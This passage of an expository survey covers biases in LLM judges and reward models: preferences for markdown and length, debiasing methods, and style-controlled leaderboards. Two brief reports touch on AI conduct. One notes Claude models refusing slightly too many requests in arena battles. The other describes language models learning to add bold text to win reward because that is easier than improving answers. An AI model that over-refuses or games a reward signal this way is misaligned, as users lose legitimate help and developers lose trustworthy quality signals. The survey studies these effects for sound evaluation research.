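Tiwari also compared the judges with humans separately for each decoding configuration, but treats these results as mainly descriptive because the groups are small. With 100 answers per group, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.47. The correlations for two configurations would have to differ by roughly 0.25 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Even a clear difference might come from the answers rather than the judges, since a setting that makes all the answers equally bad leaves little variation for any judge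 to track.

### Errors that averaging can and cannot remove

The judge's temperature mostly adds noise, and averaging repeated scores removes most of it. Temperature also shifts the average score slightly, but this matters little when the same judge scores every system at the same temperature. Small numerical differences at temperature 0 also act largely as noise, although an evaluator has to run the judge again to see them. The generator's temperature adds noise that only new answers can average out, and it can also change the answers' average quality. Two models tested at different temperatures may therefore score differently because of the setting.

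A token limit that cuts off answers or verdicts creates a bias, which is worst when the limit affects one system more than another. More data made Ballı's false result look more certain. The order of the answers also creates a bias. Running the comparison in both orders can cancel much of it, but repeating the comparison in the same order cannot remove it. Changing the temperature also cannot fix a judge that has stopped distinguishing between answers. With the Mistral update, for example, the scores stayed bunched at every temperature tested.

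## The same content with and without markdown

Judges can also prefer one kind of formatting, and averaging repeated verdicts doesn't remove this bias either. To measure it, researchers give the judge two versions of an answer with the same content, one with markdown headings, bullet points and bold text and the other in plain paragraphs. The judge compares them in both orders. If it picks the markdown version both times, it is responding to the formatting rather than the position.

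Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran this test on five judges with 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, facts, instruction following and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both versions of every answer. The judges could also declare a tie, which is the right verdict if only the layout differs. The bias score is

$$b = P(\text{prefers markdown}) - P(\text{prefers prose})$$

If a judge picks markdown in 88% of comparisons and prose in 12%, its score is +0.76. It would get the same score by picking markdown in 76% and declaring a tie in the rest. The markdown scores below are averages over both orders, so a preference for one position cancels out.

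| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Soumik concludes that formatting bias is larger than length bias for every judge, but Llama's length score is slightly higher than its markdown score.

Soumik measured position bias by showing each judge two identical answers, which makes a tie the obvious verdict, and found a bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges. Order mattered more when the answers differed. Soumik ran GPT-4o in both orders on 400 pairs from MT-Bench and counted any disagreement as a tie. This raised its share of ties from 4% to 21%, so the two orders must have produced different verdicts on at least one pair in six. Newer judges may have less of this problem. In *Cheap, Consistent,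 Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

The preference for markdown also varied by topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude picked markdown in all 20 comparisons on mathematics, but Claude had no net preference in creative writing. GPT-4o's average was low, but it preferred markdown on factual questions (+0.40) and the version without markdown in creative writing (−0.45). Headings and numbered steps probably help readers more in a proof than in a story, so some of the preference may reflect a real benefit.

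### What people chose on the same pairs

To check whether readers share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 of the pairs. The last column gives the bias score for their choices and for the judges' verdicts on the same pairs.

| | Chose markdown | Chose prose | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | +0.94 |
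| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | +0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | +0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | +0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | +0.13 |

Soumik compares only how often each judge chose markdown, which understates Llama's bias. Llama declared a tie on about a quarter of the pairs, while the two people never did. When Llama picked a winner, it almost always picked markdown.

This study is very small. Soumik gives a 95% interval of about 13 percentage points either side of the human figure, so the true share could be as high as 70%. That is still well below the Gemini models and Claude, but close to Llama's 73%. Soumik was also one of the two raters, knew the hypothesis and could see which answer had markdown. However, one rater chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, so leaving out Soumik's choices would not change the conclusion. The two agreed on only 53% of pairs,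 about what chance would produce, so neither version was clearly better.

Thirty pairs are too few to show whether people prefer markdown for technical answers, where the judges' preference was strongest. The pairs are also synthetic, and a model can omit details or make them less precise when it rewrites an answer in another format. The results are firm evidence that several judges widely used in 2025 favoured markdown far more than these two readers did, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

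### Longer answers and the truncation control

Soumik measured length bias with 50 pairs, each containing a short answer and an expanded version meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded versions 178. In 16 pairs the expanded version came out shorter than the original, so the bias score depends on which answer was actually longer.

One of the paper's four main claims is that every judge preferred the shorter answer, but in its results three of the five preferred the longer one. The claim is probably left over from an earlier analysis that confused length with position. The paper also describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but Claude's score of −0.12 doesn't establish any preference, because with only 50 pairs, chance can move a score by up to about 0.27 in either direction.

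A judge may pick longer answers because they are more complete. Soumik's truncation control uses 25 pairs, each made up of a complete answer, averaging 485 words, and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. The judges picked the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time.

The control is little help in assessing the Gemini models and Llama, because a judge that only counted words would also pass it. Claude and GPT-4o do seem able to tell useful content from filler, because they nearly always picked the complete answer but showed no clear preference for padded ones.

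### Changing the prompt or combining verdicts

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. But it raised the length scores of four of the five judges, including GPT-4o's, which rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

Running each comparison in both orders changed the markdown scores by at most 0.06. A small change is expected because a judge that favors markdown will pick the markdown answer in either position. Combining both orders with step-by-step reasoning and a five-part rubric reduced Llama's score to 0.35 but raised Claude's to 0.73.

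The combined method also raised Claude's agreement with human raters on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%. A judge can therefore agree with people more often overall while its preference for markdown stays the same or grows.

Soumik recommends putting all answers into one format before judging them. This prevents the problem, but it doesn't suit tasks in which layout is part of the answer's quality. The main alternative is to leave the answers unchanged and adjust the rankings statistically.

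### Newer judges and wrong answers in good formatting

A preference for markdown matters most when two answers are about equally good. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested cases where one answer is clearly better, using 500 pairs of answers to mathematics questions. In each pair, the wrong answer had professional formatting, with equations, step headings and labels, and the right answer was plain text. This table shows how often three judges picked the right answer.

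| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warned about formatting bias | Critiqued its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

Formatting rarely led these judges to pick a wrong answer, and some of their errors were probably ordinary mathematical mistakes. The test can't show whether they still favour markdown when both answers are right, because a small bonus for formatting might never outweigh a mathematical error.

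The warning didn't help, but asking the judge to check its own verdict for formatting bias did. This gain is hard to interpret because the formatting was always on the wrong answer, so a judge that had started penalizing formatting itself would also have scored higher. Lukassen and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of padding and fake citations by adding them to the better answer as well as the worse one.

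### How the preference enters reward models

Developers use some automated graders, such as reward models, to improve other models. They train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. The reward model then scores new answers, and developers train a language model to write answers that score highly. A formatting bias in the reward model can therefore change how the language model writes.

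In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers that contained a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and had graders compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with a list 76%. FsfairX, a widely used reward model, picked the version with bold text 95.5% of the time. Another team had retrained FsfairX to reduce several other biases. The retrained model picked bold text less often (77.5%), but it picked lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%.

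Very little biased data is enough to create such a preference. The researchers first trained a reward model after deleting every example with bold text or lists from its training data. It picked the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs that always marked the version with a list as better. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model picked lists 77.5% of the time. The same share of pairs favouring bold text raised its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

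Training then amplifies the bias. A language model writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring one more likely. Adding bold text is easier than improving an explanation, so the language model quickly learns to add it. The effect was strongest when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training. After one round with 20,000 questions, the language model used about as much formatting as one trained on 60,000 questions in a single batch, and later rounds increased its formatting further.

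### Splitting the reward into quality and format

To correct this, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer two numbers, one for quality and one for format. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_a - r_b))}, \qquad r = r_{\text{quality}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

Training also minimises a penalty based on $n$, the number of bold words or list items in each answer:

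$$|\text{corr}(r_{\text{quality}}, n)| - \text{corr}(r_{\text{format}}, n)$$

The first term pushes the correlation between quality and formatting towards zero, and the second pushes the format score to rise with the amount of formatting. After training, the researchers use only the quality score. (The paper names the format score at this point, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose a formatted answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.6 for format, and a plain one scores 1.3 and 0.1. The formatted answer wins on the total, 1.6 to 1.4, even though the plain one scored higher for quality.

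The table compares this method with the simpler approach of deleting all formatted answers from the training data. The last two columns show accuracy on parts of RewardBench after the researchers removed the pairs that formatting might have influenced.

| Reward model | Picks bold version | Picks list version | Accuracy, difficult chat | Accuracy, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
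| Two-part reward | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 89.7% |
| Formatted answers deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 81.4% |

Both methods removed nearly all of the preference, but deleting the formatted answers meant discarding 57% of the training pairs and made the reward model less accurate.

Bold text is so rare that many small batches of training data contain none, so the correlation in the two-part method's penalty can't be calculated for them. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs with formatting together and skipped the penalty for the rest. Without this step, correcting for bold text cut accuracy on ordinary chat from 98.3% to 84.2%.

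The method also assumes that formatting and quality are unrelated. If stronger models write better answers and also use more markdown, quality and markdown use will be correlated in the training data, and forcing that correlation to zero will penalise some good answers.

### Removing a direction from a trained reward model

Two studies from 2026 tried to correct reward models without retraining them. In March, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a linear probe, which looks for a single direction in the numbers a model uses internally to represent text. They averaged these numbers over long correct answers and over short correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ for wordiness. They then removed that direction from the representation $h$ of every new answer:

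$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If an answer's representation were just (3, 4) and the wordiness direction were (1, 0), removing that direction would leave (0, 4). The reward model then scores the answer from what remains.

In an older reward model, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. Across five reward models, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Developers had trained several newer models not to favour long answers, and these models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

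Fein and colleagues found that rewards depended slightly on how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, a bias they class as too complex to correct by removing a single direction. They did not test markdown, but formatting habits may be part of that resemblance, so markdown bias could be harder to correct than length bias. *SteerRM* (2026) compares a reward model's internal features on matched markdown and plain answers, and suppresses the features that respond to the formatting.

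### Holding biased neurons at a fixed value

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (April 2026) looked for neurons (the units that produce a model's internal numbers) whose activity rose or fell with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the question. They then fixed each of these neurons, under 2% of the total, at its median value whenever the reward model scored an answer.

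They tested the method on RM-Bench, which applies the matched-pair idea to right and wrong answers. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes it, each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed markdown. The better answer has the richer style in the Easy comparisons, and the worse answer has it in the Hard ones. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both sets.

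| Reward model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM, neurons fixed | 86.2% | 47.6% |
| GRM, length correction | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 89.0% | 49.0% |
| FsfairX, length correction | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| INF (70 billion parameters) | 92.8% | 52.4% |

Without a correction, even the largest model did little better than chance when the worse answer had the richer style. Fixing the neurons hardly changed this. The length correction, an older method, estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the estimate. It almost eliminated the effect of style on GRM's scores and raised GRM's overall accuracy from 68.0% to 68.9%, but it overcorrected FsfairX.

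Part of a biased model's Easy score comes from the bias, so removing the bias should lower that score. Shinoda and colleagues nevertheless count lower Easy scores as a drawback of the length correction and present their own method as avoiding it.

Their method also had little effect on the preference for bold text. They used the reward models to choose the best and worst of several answers as training pairs. Excluding pairs with equal amounts of bold text, GRM's preferred answer had more of it in 65.3% of pairs before they corrected the neurons and 65.0% afterwards. For FsfairX, the share rose from 67.1% to 68.3%. A language model that used 14.8 bold markers per answer before training used 21.2 after training with the original GRM and 20.1 with the corrected one.

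A test made up only of Hard comparisons can't detect overcorrection. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, includes real conversations in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer than the one they preferred and had at least as much markdown. A reward model that simply gave lower scores to long, formatted answers would do very well on those.

### Judges that agree because they share a preference

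On Soumik's factual questions, four of the five judges had markdown scores between +0.70 and +1.00. A majority vote among them would usually pick markdown, and their agreement would look like evidence that the markdown answer was better.

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) argue that much of the agreement between judges comes from shared surface cues such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models on 100 writing tasks at eleven temperatures, which produced 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72 on average.

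This gap doesn't by itself show that the judges relied on surface cues. The models' average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10, so almost any competent judge would rank most of them correctly. Averaging over 100 tasks also removes much of the noise in single scores.

In a second experiment, each judge first wrote down relevant knowledge and its own likely biases, then created a rubric. In the main comparison, agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 on answers from a large Qwen3 model. One task asked for a pitch to investors in a Chinese tutoring company. With the ordinary rubric, Gemini gave the answer 9.9 and Claude gave it 9.3, and both praised its professional presentation. Neither accounted for China's 2021 ban on this kind of for-profit tutoring. After recalling the ban, Claude lowered its score to 6.5, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

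The example shows that judges can praise a polished answer and miss a fatal flaw, but agreement may have fallen simply because judges with different rubrics grade different things. In a separate comparison, Song and colleagues gave the judges the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) and let them write their own criteria under each. This alone raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.54 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.25 to 0.70 for Qwen3. The researchers conclude that about 62% of agreement comes from the shared structure of the rubric. But shared headings may also help judges agree on real quality, and the study can't separate that effect from the effect of structure alone without human scores or answers in different formats.

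Comparing judges with an outside reference is a better test. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted the results of A/B tests, experiments that show two versions of something to different users. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than they agreed with the real results. Repeated votes from the same judge also added little. If $n$ votes have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

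$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With correlations between 0.34 and 0.51, sixteen votes were worth only about two or three.

What judges are grading also affects how far their agreement can be trusted. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five judges and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. On task quality, the judges agreed with the people 88% as well as the people agreed with each other. On two more subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%.

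## Correcting leaderboards for length and formatting by regression

The usual way to adjust a ranking statistically is regression. It estimates how much differences in length and formatting affected the verdicts, then predicts what the verdicts would be if those differences were zero.

An early version of this method corrected AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark of 805 instructions like those people give a chatbot. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, which is 50% for a model compared with itself.

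Developers could raise a model's uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate just by asking it for longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 Turbo to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

### Predicting the win rate at equal length

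The correction describes each verdict with three terms:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{baseline}}}{s}\right) + \psi \gamma_x\right)$$

As in the threshold model, the logistic function, $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, turns the total into a probability.

- $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- The second term is the effect of length. $L$ is the length of each answer, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi$ is how much length helps. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's counts as 0.76 and one three standard deviations longer as only 0.995.
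- $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi$ is how strongly the model's results depend on it.

The length coefficient comes from comparing a model's results on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline with its results where it wrote less. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero, predict every verdict again and average the predictions.

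Suppose a model has $\theta = -0.4$ and $\phi = 1$, and its answers to two instructions are each one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The second instruction is hard for the baseline.

| | Model term | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction 1 | −0.4 | 0.76 | 0 | 59% | 40% |
| Instruction 2 | −0.4 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 70% | 52% |
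| Average | | | | 65% | 46% |

The model seems to beat the baseline, but the regression predicts that it would narrowly lose if its answers were as short.

### What the length correction changed

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. The correction also changed the order of some models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an uncorrected win rate of 15.8%, while a fine-tuned Mistral model whose answers were more than twice as long had 34.9%. With length controlled, their win rates were 30.2% and 30.0%.

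The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Chatbot Arena did not yet correct for length, so the increase suggests that its voters favoured long answers less strongly than the judge did. Otherwise, removing the judge's preference should have lowered the agreement. The evidence for an improvement is not conclusive, though, with a p-value of 0.07.

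A regression can wrongly attribute the effect of poor quality to short length. Dubois and colleagues demonstrated this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The short answers nearly always lost, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted far better results at equal length. This correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, or to 12.2% with a penalty on large values of $\phi$. Cutting the answers would not have improved GPT-4's score, because the versions on the leaderboard scored at least 30% with their answers intact. But the same error can occur without any manipulation if a model writes shorter answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

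Telling a model how long its answers should be can still change its corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. The paper argues that many questions have no well-defined expected length. This is also a problem for the correction, which compares answers at the baseline's length even when a good answer needs more.

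### From one baseline to a whole ranking

*Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group LMSYS, extended the method to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), which LMSYS ran at the time. A visitor asks a question, reads two anonymous answers and votes for the better one.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its battles, particularly those against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found two likely reasons: GPT-4o-mini's distinctive style of lists and line breaks and, unrelated to style, Claude's refusal of slightly too many requests.

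Arena rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating $r$ so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Style control adds a term for each feature of style:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(r_A - r_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is how much that feature helps. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens and the number of headers, lists and bold elements. It divided each difference by the sum of the two values, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. It then standardised the results, so $z_k = 1$ means a difference of one standard deviation.

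The coefficient for length was 0.249. If models A and B have equal ratings and A's answer is one standard deviation longer, A wins with probability logistic(0.249), or 56%. Arena ratings use a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so this advantage is worth 43 points. If A always wrote that much more than B and won 56% of their battles, an ordinary ranking would put A 43 points ahead, while style control would give them equal ratings.

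The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. But when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers usually contain more lists, and when features tend to occur together, the effect attributed to each depends on which ones the regression includes.

With all four features controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

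*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for how long an answer takes to load. However, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes in August 2025 that the search leaderboard went back to ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings by default, because style affected votes differently when models could search the web.

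### Style control for an automated judge

Arena-Hard, whose 500 requests come from Chatbot Arena users, adopted the same correction. In its original form, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, in both orders. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, added the four style features to the model that turns these verdicts into scores. To test the correction, they gave several models instructions about style. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 70B:

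| Instruction to the model | Uncorrected score | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Explain in as much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use as much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking for detail raised the uncorrected score by 9 points but lowered the corrected one by about 2. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the corrected scores by manipulating length or markdown, but they tested only four instructions on three models, which is too few to support that claim. The markdown instruction also lowered Llama's corrected score by almost 7 points, so either the instruction made the answers worse or the correction penalised markdown too heavily.

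On a measure that counts only confident differences between models, the corrected benchmark had 98.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking, compared with 94.4% for the uncorrected benchmark. The uncorrected benchmark also reached 98.6% agreement with the uncorrected human ranking on similar requests. Agreement was therefore highest when both rankings were corrected for style or neither was, which doesn't mean that style control made the judge more like people in general.

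### A test on 137,293 French votes

The largest recent test of style control comes from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, September 2026) analysed 137,293 of its votes. People cast all of them on conversations in French, so the study is about readers' preferences, not those of an automated judge. The researchers left out ties and measured only the text that a voter could see when voting.

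They fitted the Bradley-Terry model with more and more features. For each feature, the table shows how much higher a model's odds of winning were when its answer exceeded the other by one standard deviation.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
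| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

These are changes in odds, which look larger than the corresponding changes in probability. In an even contest, 19% higher odds raise the chance of winning from 50% to 54%, and 11% higher odds raise it to 53%.

The last column comes from the joint model, which covers the 127,092 battles with complete measurements. On those same battles, the figure for bold text was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language, so the fall to 11.0% isn't due to the smaller sample. In the joint model, length raised the odds by 8.3%. Vocabulary variety, measured as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens, raised them by 16.8%, more than bold text did. Varied vocabulary might reflect better writing, or specific names and technical terms.

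Without model ratings in the regression, bold text appears to raise the odds of winning by 29.1%, partly because models that win more often also use more bold text. Including the ratings accounts for any advantage a model has in every battle, but not for one it has only on some questions.

A single coefficient also hides differences between tasks. When Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the questions with keyword rules, code blocks raised the odds by 13.1% for programming questions and lowered them by 6.1% for writing tasks, although the overall estimate was close to zero. The sorting is rough, and about a third of the questions fell into no category, but the contrast makes sense. A correction that uses the average coefficient makes the same adjustment for a code block in a poem as for one in a program.

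The coefficients can differ between arenas and between rounds in the same arena. In RSI Arena, human visitors compared chatbots that AI agents had trained from the same base model. Huang and colleagues estimated that the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 in the first round to −0.01 in the second, while the coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39. The rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes, so chance could explain much of the difference between them. A small arena therefore cannot correct its ranking very precisely.

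### Large changes in rank, no clear gain in accuracy

Controlling for all the features at once moved 36 of Compar:IA's 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. Yet the full regression predicted the winner of 64.2% of battles, barely more than the 63.5% predicted by the regression with formatting alone. Many ratings are close together, so small corrections can move a model many places.

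If style control removes a bias, we might expect the corrected ranking to agree better with capability tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this on seven benchmarks. The table shows rank correlations for four of them.

| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | Everything controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined measure) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
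| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and controlling for everything lowered it on six. Every 95% interval for these changes includes zero, so the correction may have hurt slightly, made no difference or helped somewhat. The result was similar for the ten chatbots in RSI Arena, where progress on benchmarks correlated with human ratings at 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after.

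The Epoch comparison also misses some of the most striking changes. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the corrected order more plausible, but the comparison includes neither model. Benchmarks of this kind also don't settle what a good answer is, because they mostly check whether a model reaches a correct result, while a reader may also care whether the explanation is clear.

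### Bias, benefit or sign of quality

The dispute over style control is about why people and judges prefer longer, more formatted answers.

Style may distract voters from content. *Style Outweighs Substance*, which tests methods for training models on preferences, found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. If voters are distracted in the same way, an uncorrected leaderboard rewards developers for adding bold text instead of improving answers.

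People may also prefer formatted answers because formatting helps them read. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals in teaching materials helped people remember and apply what they learned. Choosing between two chatbots is a different task from studying, but a reader looking for the main point of a long answer may benefit in the same way. Formatting would then be part of an answer's quality, and correcting for it would remove that part from the score.

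Style can also correlate with quality without causing it. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. On Compar:IA, models that used more formatting had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because formatting wins votes, because better models happen to format more, or both.

In RSI Arena, GPT-6 Astra trained one of the chatbots, and NVIDIA's own chatbot, built from the same base model, served as a reference. Between the two rounds, the median length of answers from Astra's chatbot fell from 519 tokens to 305.

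| Rating | First round, NVIDIA | First round, Astra's | Second round, NVIDIA | Second round, Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1,182 | 1,161 | 1,134 | 1,041 |
| Style controlled | 1,094 | 1,095 | 1,054 | 1,061 |

The raw gap grew from 21 points to 93, while the controlled ratings stayed level. Late in the second round, NVIDIA's chatbot won 39 of the pair's 65 direct battles and Astra's won 18. If voters simply favored longer answers, brevity didn't make Astra's answers worse, but if voters missed the detail, the answers had become worse for them and style control hid the decline. The rounds also had different questions and opponents, so length may not be the only reason the gap widened.

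The case for a correction is stronger when a language model casts the votes than when people do. Evaluators can check a model judge against human preferences, and the AlpacaEval correction brought the judge's ranking closer to the human one. When people vote, their preferences are what the leaderboard is meant to measure, so correcting the scores requires someone to decide which of those preferences should count.

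### Why observed votes cannot settle it

A regression can only use the answers that models actually wrote. Suppose two models are equally good overall, and A wins 55% of the battles in which it uses more bold text than B and 45% of the battles in which it uses less. Voters may like bold text, or A may use more of it on subjects it knows well, where it has more key points to emphasise, and voters may like the better content. Both explanations predict the same votes, so more votes would not help tell them apart. Adding a measure of content quality to the regression would help, but evaluators who had a reliable measure would have little need for the votes.

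Removing the bold text without changing the words should eliminate A's advantage if voters like bold text, but not if they like the content. A randomised experiment can test this by using a coin toss to decide whether each voter sees the answer with or without its bold text. The coin toss is unrelated to the subject or quality of the answer, so any reliable difference in votes must come from the formatting. The matched pairs of markdown and plain answers in the previous section apply the same principle to judges.

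Such an experiment would need only a small share of a large arena's votes. Roughly 4,900 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 54% in an answer's chance of winning. That is under 4% of the number in the Compar:IA study. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending them two years later.

In the full model, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange and by 3.1% when they voted after several. Formatting may matter less once voters have seen how a chatbot handles follow-up questions. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Randomly varying the formatting in both kinds of conversation would show whether its effect shrinks in longer ones.

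Randomising the format would show that bold text wins votes, but not whether it wins them by distracting readers or by helping them. To find that out, an experiment would need to measure something besides preference, such as how well people can use the answer afterwards. Length is harder to randomise than bold text, because making an answer longer or shorter nearly always changes what it says.

### The case for publishing both rankings

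Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. The raw ranking shows which answers people chose, whatever influenced them. The adjusted ranking estimates which answers they would have chosen if the measured features had been equal. The adjustment matters little for a model that ranks 5th on both lists, but one that moves from 2nd to 28th needs a closer look, though the size of the move doesn't show which rank is right.

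They also want arenas to state what the adjustment removes. "Controlled for length and formatting" can suggest that the adjustment removed only a distortion, when it may also have removed some of the value of a complete answer. The choice of features also matters, because Compar:IA's rankings changed more when the researchers controlled for length and language as well as formatting. They therefore recommend fixing the adjustments in advance, so that nobody can choose features after seeing which models benefit.

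## How the ends of a scale can create or hide an effect

Many evaluations measure how much scores change. For example, a researcher might add an instruction to a prompt and compare the judge's scores before and after. To find out whether the instruction helped one group of answers more than another, the researcher subtracts one group's gain from the other's. This calculation, called a difference-in-differences, can give a very misleading result when one group starts near the end of the scale.

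Suppose a judge scores from 1 to 5, with decimals allowed, and a new prompt raises the underlying quality of two groups of answers by 1.0 point each.

| Group | Score before | Quality after | Score after | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
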